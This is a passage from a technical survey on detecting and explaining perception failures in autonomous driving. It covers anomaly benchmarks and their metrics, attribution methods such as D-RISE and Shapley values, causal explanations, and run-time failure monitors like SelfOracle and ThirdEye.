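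*CODA* (2022) tests object detectors, which output boxes. It has 1,500 real scenes with about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories.

Bad weather is scarce in most of these sets. Chan and colleagues collected another 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because these images differed too much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) presents ComsAmy, a benchmark that combines unknown objects with varied weather and more complicated scenes.

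### Scoring the detectors

For most of these benchmarks, testers compare the anomaly score of each pixel with its label. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Blum and colleagues consider it unsuitable for ranking detectors because normal pixels far outnumber anomalous ones. They rank by average precision and also report the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95), which is the share of normal pixels that score above the threshold when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels.

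Most flagged pixels can be false alarms even when a method's FPR95 is low. In the obstacle track, obstacles take up 0.12 per cent of all pixels and clear road 39.08 per cent. Image resynthesis has an FPR95 of 4.7 per cent on this track. When its threshold is set to find 95 per cent of obstacle pixels, it flags 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11 per cent of all pixels correctly and 0.047 × 39.08 = 1.84 per cent wrongly, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle.

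Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. The best method in Chan and colleagues' original test of the anomaly track had a pixel average precision of 85.5 per cent. When they scored it by region instead, requiring an overlap of only about a quarter, the method missed 85 of the 262 anomalies and reported 413 false ones in 100 images.

### Results up to 2026

The first three rows below come from Chan and colleagues and the others from Mu and colleagues. AP is average precision, and all values are percentages.

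| Method | Anomaly track: AP | FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.33 | 1.98 | 93.20 | 0.20 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.92 | 4.90 | 95.29 | 0.07 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.60 | 7.70 | 94.50 | 0.05 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.88 | 54.33 | 88.90 | 0.30 |
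| LARAD (2026) | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 |

Maximised entropy is a confidence score from a network trained to be unsure about foreign objects. OoDDINO uses Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that locates objects from text prompts. OoDDINO has the lowest FPR95 on obstacles but is well behind on the anomaly track. He et al. claim state-of-the-art results for their CLIP-based method, which Mu et al. did not include in their comparison.

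Detectors have improved greatly since 2019, but their ranking depends heavily on the test set. PixOOD reaches an average precision of 96.39 per cent on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, but only 68.88 per cent on the anomaly track, a revised and enlarged version of that set. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, it leads LARAD by 93.55 to 77.81 per cent. A developer who chose a detector from its results on one test set could easily pick the wrong one for other roads. Chan and colleagues warn against reading their benchmark as a safety guarantee, since its images are far from covering every type of anomaly.

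### Detecting fog, rain and foreign streets

Schmidt and colleagues combined a detector for unknown objects with one for unfamiliar images. They detected unknown objects with two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, but showed only examples of the results, such as a bear that both networks outlined. Their main experiments were on whole images. They trained on Cityscapes and tested whether a Gaussian mixture could distinguish images in other datasets from Cityscapes images. For comparison, they also averaged each network's pixel uncertainties over the image.

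| Test images | Gaussian mixture: FPR95 | AUROC | Prior2Former's average uncertainty: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.33 | 99.89 | 44.87 |
| Other German streets (A2D2) | 0.59 | 99.86 | 18.50 |
| Indian streets (IDD) | 0.79 | 99.78 | 70.16 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 4.53 | 99.07 | 49.65 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 64.11 | 84.50 | 66.01 |

The nearest-neighbour method did about as well as the Gaussian mixture. Averaged uncertainty often did worse than guessing, and it ranked most of the familiar images as stranger than those from the other German streets. Schmidt and colleagues explain that these networks learned to react to small unknown objects, and that averaging hides where in the image the uncertainty lies.

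The near-perfect values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the first three sets come from different cameras than Cityscapes, and the detector may have recognised the camera rather than the weather or the streets. Only the last two rows use Cityscapes scenes with changed weather, and the detector performs by far the worst on fog.

In tests on artificially damaged images, detection improved as the damage grew. However, the smallest white patches were left out because the detector did not find them reliably.

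One test of unknown-object detection used Lost and Found images with three densities of artificial fog added. U3HS's average precision fell from 55.8 per cent in clear images to 50.1 per cent in the thickest fog, and its FPR95 rose from 26.1 to 40.8 per cent. Prior2Former was hardly affected, and its average precision rose from 66.6 to 69.6 per cent. Fog may have hidden background that otherwise caused false alarms. The Gaussian mixture, which was used to detect the fog itself, still had an FPR95 of 47.8 per cent in the thickest fog.

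### One frame in 10,000

Benchmarks contain far more corner cases than a normal drive. Every image in Chan and colleagues' anomaly track has at least one anomaly, and Blum and colleagues removed Lost and Found images that had none. Suppose instead that one frame in 10,000 holds a corner case, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. A million frames then give the following counts:

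| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary frame | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of 50,090 alarms, about 0.2 per cent, are real. At 20 frames a second, the car would get an average of one false alarm a second. It cannot brake for each of them, and a human supervisor would soon ignore them.

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.33 per cent, which Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian mixture reached on ACDC, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.01 per cent. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would remove only some of the false alarms, because consecutive frames look alike and a detector that is wrong about one is often wrong about the next.

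### Choosing data offline

The same detector can be useful for sorting recordings after a drive, when a false alarm takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time but endangers nobody. It selects about 50,000 of a million frames and keeps 95 of the 100 corner cases, so corner cases are 19 times as common in the selection as in the full recordings. If a person needs five seconds to check a frame, the selection takes about 70 hours and the full set almost 1,400.

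Offline users also don't need a fixed threshold. They can rank all the frames and look at as many as they have time for, and Bolte and colleagues propose letting users control the number this way. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest using the method to choose test data as well as training data. The five corner cases below the threshold remain a problem, since nobody looks at the frames the detector didn't flag.

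Using a network's own uncertainty to choose which frames to label is a form of active learning. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) report in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that labelling the images a network is uncertain about can significantly improve image classifiers. But they note that most of the studies were academic and had not sufficiently shown that the approach works for real data collection.

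### Does a high score predict a misperception?

The benchmarks test whether a score picks out unusual things, not whether the perception module gets them wrong. For objects outside the known classes, the two largely coincide, because a segmentation network has no correct label for them. Object detectors have similar trouble. On *CODA*'s images, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8 per cent.

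The link is weaker for unfamiliar conditions, in which the objects themselves are known. Schmidt and colleagues compared how well the Gaussian mixture detected fog with how well the two networks segmented the foggy images. The visibility figures are approximate conversions of the fog density:

| Fog density (visibility) | FPR95 | Prior2Former: mean IoU | U3HS: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (600 m) | 84.25 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
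| 0.01 (300 m) | 44.82 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 (150 m) | 6.96 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Thicker fog was easier to detect and degraded the segmentation more. The correlations between FPR95 and mean IoU are 0.97 and 0.99, but they are based on three points, too few for either to be statistically significant. They also compare fog densities, not individual images, so within one density the images with the highest scores may not be the ones in which the network overlooked something.

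A false alarm in an anomaly benchmark can be a correct warning of a misperception. Blum and colleagues saw many high anomaly scores on ordinary background in Lost and Found scenes that looked different from Cityscapes, and the segmentation network often mislabeled parts of the same scenes. The benchmark counts these scores as errors because the background contains no unknown object.

Misperceptions of familiar things are the hardest for these detectors. A pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car is neither new nor rare, so these scores may not give her a high value, although Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors miss such people much more often than others. Blum and colleagues treat detecting a network's wrong labels as a separate task from detecting anomalies, because wrong labels also result from image noise, the network's uncertainty and unequal numbers of training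 examples per class.

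## Explaining a single detection or miss

An anomaly score can flag a frame, but it doesn't explain why the detector missed someone in it. Explanation methods look for the reason in the image or inside the network. Many produce an attribution map, or heatmap, which shows how much each region of the image contributed to one output.

The methods are easiest to follow on a detection that worked. A man is crossing the street at noon, and the detector reports him as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.90. An engineer covers parts of him with grey patches, runs the detector again and notes the confidence each time (the numbers are invented):

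| Visible parts | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Head | 0.10 |
| Torso | 0.20 |
| Legs | 0.30 |
| Head and torso | 0.30 |
| Head and legs | 0.60 |
| Torso and legs | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Several of the methods below are different ways of summarising such a table.

Engineers have used explanation methods in driving for years. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) groups the earlier work in line with a review by Kuznietsov and colleagues from the same year. Some teams built models that people can read from the start, such as a traffic-sign detector made of logical rules. Others imitated a network with a simpler model, watched its heatmaps for anomalies, or used interpretable methods to check it offline. Most explanation methods used in driving need access to the network's internals. Researchers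 have studied explanations for object detectors less than for image classifiers, and *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) still describes research on explaining detectors as scarce.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the feature maps of one intermediate layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly one learned feature responds at each place in the image. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the response of feature map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions and y the man's pedestrian score, the weight of the feature map is

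αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The derivative is the change in the score for a small rise in the response. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

With two feature maps weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a place on the man's legs with responses 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A place on the wall behind him with responses 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0. A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it in colour.

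This is fast, but it suits classifiers better than detectors. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to the detector YOLOv3 and got heatmaps that lit up all objects of similar classes. In that network, one feature map holds the outputs for many objects at once, so the man's heatmap would also mark the other people in the street. A later method, ODAM, adapts Grad-CAM to single detections, though its results depend on which layer the engineer picks.

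### Random masks

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues proposed D-RISE as an alternative that needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It extends a method for image classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had introduced in *RISE*. For the man on the crossing, it works as follows:

1. A program draws thousands of random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, in which every cell has an even chance of being visible, and the program enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it at random.
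2. The detector runs on each masked image and produces a new set of candidate boxes.
3. The program compares every candidate with the man's original detection. The similarity is the IoU of the boxes, times the similarity of their class probabilities, times the candidate's objectness (the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all).
4. The highest similarity becomes the weight of the mask, and the heatmap is the sum of all masks multiplied by their weights.

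If a mask hides the man's head and the best candidate has an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.7, the mask's weight is the product of these values, 0.53. If another mask hides his legs and the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, its weight is only 0.12. A candidate in the wrong place therefore gives the mask a low weight, even when the class is right.

The table above is a miniature version, where each row is one mask and the confidence is its weight. The legs are visible in four rows, whose weights add up to 2.4. The same sum is 2.0 for the torso and 1.9 for the head. A patch of wall that had no effect on the confidence would still score about 1.5, half of the total, so only the differences between regions are informative.

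With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. INCX, a tool by Calderón-Peña and colleagues, is about a hundred times faster, which makes it fast enough for video. It computes a heatmap for the first frame, then moves and scales it with the object's box. This assumes that the object does not turn, change shape or become covered. A walking person changes shape with every step, so the copied heatmap is only approximate.

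### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n regions of the image, and v(S) is the detector's score when only the regions in S are visible. The share of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This amounts to uncovering the regions one by one in every possible order and averaging what region i adds.

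The man's three parts can be added in six orders. His legs come first in two of them and add 0.30 each time. They come second in two others, adding 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 after the head and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 after the torso. In the last two orders they come third and add 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 each time. The average for the legs is 2.7/6 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the torso and 0.20 for the head, and the three shares add up to the full 0.90.

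*BSED* (2023) applies the formula to object detectors and represents missing information with a black image. An exact calculation requires running the detector once for every combination of regions. Three regions have eight combinations, but a grid of 16 by 16 cells has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, so in practice programs estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

A single number per region also doesn't show how regions combine to affect the score. The head alone scores 0.10 and the legs alone 0.30, but together they score 0.60, so 0.20 comes from their interaction. The head and torso together score the sum of their separate scores, so they have no interaction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, compute such interactions along with the Shapley values, for both the class and the position of the box. The Shapley formula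 works for any set of players, so an analyst can also use it to divide an error rate among conditions such as weather and distance.

The results of any method that covers parts of an image depend on what it covers them with. A black patch is a poor way to remove information about the woman in the low sun, because she is already a dark shape and a patch that exactly covered her would leave her silhouette in place.

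### Sufficient and necessary regions

Causal methods give a set of pixels instead of a score for each region. Calderón-Peña and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that lets the model detect the object when a fixed colour covers everything else. With a threshold of 0.5, the man has two such sets, one with his head and legs and the other with his torso and legs. Each scores 0.60, and removing either part from a set drops its score below the threshold.

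Finding a truly minimal set of pixels in a real image would take far too long. INCX therefore starts from a heatmap, keeps only the pixels above some level and uses binary search to find the highest level at which the detector still finds the object. With 1,000 levels, this takes about ten runs of the detector. The search relies on the assumption that revealing more of the image never loses the detection, which does not always hold for neural networks, since uncovering a patch of glare can lower the detector's score.

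Anyone can check a sufficient set by running the detector on it once, which is an advantage over a heatmap. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that the result holds only for the colour chosen to cover the rest of the image, and that the model's confidence in such a set can be very low. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) does not claim that the sets are easier for people to interpret than other explanations.

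A sufficient set also does not show how to change the outcome. Covering the man's head breaks up one sufficient set, but the detector still finds him by his torso and legs. Changing the outcome requires covering a necessary set, which is a minimal group of parts without which the detection is lost. The man's legs alone are one necessary set, because his head and torso score only 0.30 without them. His head and torso together are another.

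Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, use sufficient sets to help engineers reproduce a failure and necessary sets to help them avoid it. They test this on a simulated car with a neural controller on a track with obstacles, so they explain crashes, not detections. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient to cause it, but when obstacle 3 was removed, the car still crashed because obstacle 1 took over its role. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevented the crash.

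To find such sets without trying every combination, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, estimate each element's degree of responsibility, which they define as 1/k for an element in a minimal necessary set of k elements. The man's legs would have a responsibility of 1, and his head and torso 1/2 each.

### Counterfactual images

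A counterfactual image is the original changed as little as possible to get a different outcome. If x is the image with the woman in the low sun, c(x) is the confidence of her box and d measures the difference between two images, the task is to find the image x′ that minimises d(x, x′) while c(x′) ≥ 0.5. If her confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the sun goes behind a cloud, but only to 0.35 when she wears a lighter coat, the light affects her detection more than the coat does.

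The smallest change that restores the detection is often a faint noise pattern that means nothing to a person. Developers therefore restrict x′ to realistic pictures, usually by generating them with a second network. That network can introduce other changes. When it removes the sun, for example, it may also soften the woman's outline or brighten the pavement, and the engineer then can't tell which change restored the detection.

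Yaacov and colleagues argue that ordinary counterfactual methods include changes not needed to avoid the failure. They instead generate counterfactual scenes from necessary sets, and report a higher success rate and shorter computing times than existing methods. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) combines causal explanations and counterfactuals for medical images.

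### When there is no box to explain

The methods described so far need an output to explain. When the detector misses someone, the object list has no entry for that person, so the analyst has to choose what to explain. This can be the box that a human labeller drew, or a candidate that the detector produced and then discarded, like the woman's box with its confidence of 0.3.

D-RISE can take either a detection or a missed object as its target, because it only measures how similar the detector's candidates are to that target. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues computed a heatmap for a backpack that the detector had missed, and it highlighted the straps. They conclude that the network recognised useful features and probably lost the object in a later step. If the heatmap highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features. Gradient-based methods can start from the score of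 a weak candidate, if one exists, so the researchers go too far in claiming that these methods have nothing to start from and can't explain a miss.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, designed a method that covers misses from the outset. It cuts the image into about 100 small regions and adds them one at a time, always choosing the region that most increases

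F(S) = max(IoU · c | only S visible) + 1 − max(IoU · c | S covered).

Here c is a candidate's confidence in the right class, IoU is its overlap with the labelled box, and each maximum runs over all candidates. The first part is high when the chosen regions are enough to find the object, and the rest is high when the detector can't find it without them. One image takes 5,050 evaluations of F, each with two runs of the detector.

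For the woman, the best candidate in the full image might have an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.3, which gives a product of 0.24. If the product reaches 0.44 before the glare is uncovered and falls afterwards, the glare is causing the detector to miss her. Chen and colleagues report that on missed objects their method improved on the previous best insertion score (a measure explained below) by 36.7 per cent on MS COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Their proof that the search comes close to the best possible result assumes that every added region helps, which is not true of the glare.

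A heatmap leaves open which part of the detector failed. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses through two detectors to find out. They looked at the intermediate boxes and scores and recorded the step at which each object was lost. The percentages are shares of all misses on COCO:

| How the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
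| No proposed region covered it | 20.0 | 5.9 |
| A correction moved the box off it | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| The classifier took it for background | 58.2 | 77.9 |
| The classifier took it for another class | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| A badly placed box with a higher score suppressed the good one | 7.1 | 6.6 |

The woman belongs in the third row because a box covers her but its score is too low. An analyst who sees only the outputs can mistake a classifier error for a position error, because in many misses the only remaining box is badly placed. Miller and colleagues traced most of these misses to the classifier.

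The share of misses due to each cause varied with the images. When a robot viewed household objects from odd angles, confusion between classes was the main cause. In underground tunnels, mistaking objects for background accounted for 82.8 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6 per cent of RetinaNet's. A team working on street scenes would have to count the causes in its own images.

### The images that excite a unit most

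Other methods describe a part of the network instead of one output. Activation maximisation looks for the image that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. If aₖ(x) is the response of unit k to image x, the method solves

x* = argmax [ aₖ(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, such as those with too much fine noise, and λ sets its strength. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the response, changes all pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. The result often looks like a dreamlike texture of, say, repeated legs.

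A simpler approach is to run the network on a large set of real images and display those that activate the unit most strongly. These images may mislead, because a unit whose top nine out of 100,000 all show legs in mid-stride could also respond, a little less strongly, to fence posts. An engineer who saw only the top nine would probably call it a leg detector.

Both approaches show only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Nine such examples do not reveal how the unit behaves in the middle of its range, which determines whether it still responds to legs in shadow. A strong response also does not imply a correct detection, since later layers combine the unit with many others.

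Averaging heatmaps over many images can also leave out objects that the detector missed. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues averaged D-RISE maps for each COCO class and found that the upper body mattered most for "person". Khoshkdahan and colleagues' miss rates instead suggest that the lower body matters most. The two studies used different detectors and images, but their results may also differ because the averages exclude anyone the detector missed for lack of visible legs.

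### Concepts on a real vehicle

A concept-based explanation uses phrases such as "close to cyclist" instead of pixels. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic trial of this approach in driving so far. Its system, CW-Net, explains the planner, not the perception module, and takes the list of detected objects as given.

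The original planner generates 146 candidate paths, scores each on how human-like it is and chooses the best. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two new ones. The first rates each path on eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version, and the second computes the score from these ratings alone. Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1 per cent.

Kenny and colleagues installed it in a car from the company Motional and watched how a safety driver reacted to surprises on a private track:

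- The car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, and it set off again.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car braked at the same place again.
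- The car stopped for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious. It later emerged that the perception system had detected the cyclist, while the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. An emergency backup had stopped the car.

No heatmap of the detector would have revealed the fault in the cyclist's case, because the detector was right.

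The explanations are less reliable than these examples suggest. On average, only 23 per cent of the concepts that CW-Net reported as present were actually there, and it hardly recognised cyclists. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept ratings determine the path, not because they describe the street correctly. When the car braked beside the cone, the ratings did both. The pick-up zone test used another version, in which the concepts run alongside the original scoring layer and do not affect the decision. Even in the main version, a graded rating may carry information beyond the concept it is named after. That version ranks 146 paths almost as well as the original planner, which seems hard to do with only ten yes-or-no labels.

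### Deletion and insertion scores

A convincing heatmap can still misrepresent what the network relied on, so researchers test heatmaps with deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score measures how fast the detector's output falls as they remove regions from the image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important. The insertion score measures how fast the output rises as they add the regions to an empty image in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the detector's output, so a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

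The Shapley values rank the man's parts as legs, torso, head. Removing them in this order lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0, which gives a deletion score of 0.28. Adding them in the same order raises it from 0 to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, which gives an insertion score of 0.45. Reversing the ranking swaps the two scores.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues reported these results for YOLOv3 on COCO. The pointing score is the share of heatmaps whose brightest point lies inside the object's box:

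| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.046 | 0.456 | 0.730 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 | 0.523 |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 | 0.966 |

A heatmap gets a high pointing score for marking the object, even if the network was using the background. The other two scores use half-covered images, which are unlike anything in the training data, so the confidence may drop because the patches are strange and not because they hide something important.

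The insertion and deletion scores also favour methods that use the same operation as the tests. D-RISE makes its heatmaps by covering parts of the image, as the tests do. The two halves of Chen and colleagues' F(S) are close to the insertion and deletion scores themselves, so their reported lead of 23.7 per cent over D-RISE in insertion on COCO comes partly from optimising for the test.

### Randomised networks

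Adebayo and colleagues proposed two more basic checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing real about the classes. A heatmap that explains the trained network should change in both cases.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced nearly the same zero-shaped heatmap whether the model had been trained on real or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a widely used gradient method, and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Such heatmaps look persuasive because they mostly trace edges in the image, and objects have edges.

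Yona and colleagues replied that the outcome depends on the images. In a typical photograph, most of the edges belong to the object, so a faithful heatmap looks like an edge drawing. When they combined several objects or parts of objects in one image, guided backpropagation passed the test.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the checks to three detectors and four gradient methods. They rated how much the heatmaps changed after randomising the detector's weights, and the ratings varied more between detectors than between methods. All four methods scored 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored only 1, because the randomised network produced a chequerboard pattern. The ratings are subjective and come from 15 images, but they suggest that a method that passes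 on one detector needs to be checked again on another. D-RISE passed its own test with randomised weights.

Passing proves little, however. It shows that a heatmap depends on the network in some way, not that it marks the right regions.

### Impossibility results and replies

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. It is linear if each feature's share for a sum of two models is the sum of its shares for the two models. Shapley values have both properties.

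This can happen with the man's legs. Their share of 0.45 summarises the difference between fully covered and fully visible legs but doesn't describe what happens in between, so slightly darker trousers might lower the detector's confidence, raise it or make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. An engineer who wants to know about dark trousers can darken them in ten steps and record the confidence at each.

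The theorem shows that the shares alone can fail to reveal such local behaviour in models as flexible as neural networks, but not that every heatmap misleads. For a simple linear model, the shares do reveal this behaviour.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that usually occur together can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time. The proof relies on the fact that equally accurate models can use different features. Heads and torsos nearly always appear together, so one training run might produce a detector that relies on heads and the next a detector that relies on torsos. A faithful ranking would then have to change between the two runs. The paper proposes combining the rankings of many models, which gives a stable ranking but describes any one model less exactly. Its worked cases are decision-tree models and a linear model, not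 image networks.

The causal methods of 2025 and 2026 avoid part of this criticism because their explanations are narrower. A sufficient set is a group of pixels that produces the detection when placed on a particular background colour, which a single run of the network can confirm. It doesn't rank the pixels or predict the effect of small changes, and it applies to only one image and one network. CW-Net avoids the problem by making the explanation part of the calculation, but developers must then change the network and label concepts for hundreds of thousands of scenes.

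### Do people find faults with them?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps somebody find a fault. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues planted a fault in YOLOv3 by training it on images with a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. The detector then sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only a dot, and D-RISE marked the dot as the reason. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and they describe their analysis as retrospective.

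They also showed 32 people pairs of heatmaps, one from a stronger detector and one from a weaker one, for 242 objects that both detectors had found. The stronger detector's heatmaps got 50.2 per cent of the votes and the weaker detector's got 27.4 per cent. This measures which heatmap people trust more, but the participants did not have to find any errors.

Kenny and colleagues came closer to a practical test. They showed recordings of the three track events to 9 Motional employees and 30 members of the public, who picked a reason for the car's behaviour before and after seeing the concepts. Eight employees and 27 members of the public improved, meaning they chose the right reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one.

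Another 100 people watched scenes from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove while CW-Net ran in the background. In surprising scenes, those who saw CW-Net's concepts were clearly better than a control group at describing what information the car had and why it acted as it did. The gain was smaller when they had to predict what the car would do in a changed situation. In the first of these studies, participants chose between two reasons that the researchers had written, whereas an engineer looking at a missed pedestrian has no list of reasons to choose from.

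## Predicting perception failures while the car is driving

Engineers usually study heatmaps on recordings, after the car has already failed to detect someone. A run-time monitor runs alongside the network during driving and raises an alarm when it predicts that the network will fail. The car can then slow down, hand over to the driver, stop in a safe place or rely on another sensor. Houben and colleagues suggest that the car could also respond by switching networks, for example from one trained on city streets to one trained on motorways.

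Researchers use "failure" to mean either unsafe driving, where the vehicle leaves the road or hits something, or a detector missing an object, whether or not this affects the driving. SelfOracle and ThirdEye, two monitors tested in a simulator, predict unsafe driving. They monitor networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, so there is no list of detected objects to check for errors. Introspection methods, which use a detector's internal features, mostly predict detector errors.

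### Reconstruction error: SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) score each camera image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. They drove ten laps on each of three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, in its default sunny weather and at no more than 30 mph. They trained the autoencoder on all 124,638 images from these laps, and three steering networks on only the images from the centre camera.

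The threshold also comes from normal driving alone, because nobody can collect a representative sample of unforeseen failures. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε. If F is the cumulative distribution, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

so a share ε of normal errors should lie above it. For one network's images the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15, which puts θ at about 1.46 times the mean error for ε = 0.05 and 1.70 times for ε = 0.01. SelfOracle compares θ with an average of recent errors, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.

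In the test, each steering network drove two laps of every track in eight conditions. One was the original sunshine, and the others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. An alarm counted as correct if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best-performing type of autoencoder gave these results:

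| ε | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rates are percentages of three-second windows, so 4.6 per cent means roughly one false alarm a minute in good weather. The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which does not match its table. In changed conditions, only 28 per cent of the alarms at ε = 0.05 came before a failure.

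SelfOracle's predictions were only slightly worse when made six seconds ahead. The researchers warn that the design of the tracks may explain this, since the artificial weather made the images look abnormal long before anything went wrong. SelfOracle may therefore have been recognising bad weather, in which failures were common, more than predicting particular failures.

How the threshold is set matters as much as the score. A recurrent network that predicted each frame from earlier ones ranked the windows about as well as the best autoencoder. But with ε at 0.05, it predicted only 10 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in normal conditions, so its threshold was evidently too high.

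### Attention maps: ThirdEye

SelfOracle does not inspect the steering network, so it can miss a badly trained network driving off a sunny road if the images resemble those the autoencoder was trained on. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) therefore computes a heatmap of how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. The heatmap tends to highlight the edges of the lane in normal driving and more of the background before a failure.

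ThirdEye condenses each map into one number. If hₜ(p) is the map's value at time t and position p, and N is the number of values, the researchers try three scores:

- the average, (1/N) Σₚ hₜ(p)
- the change since the last map, (1/N) Σₚ [hₜ(p) − hₜ₋₁(p)]
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild maps from normal driving

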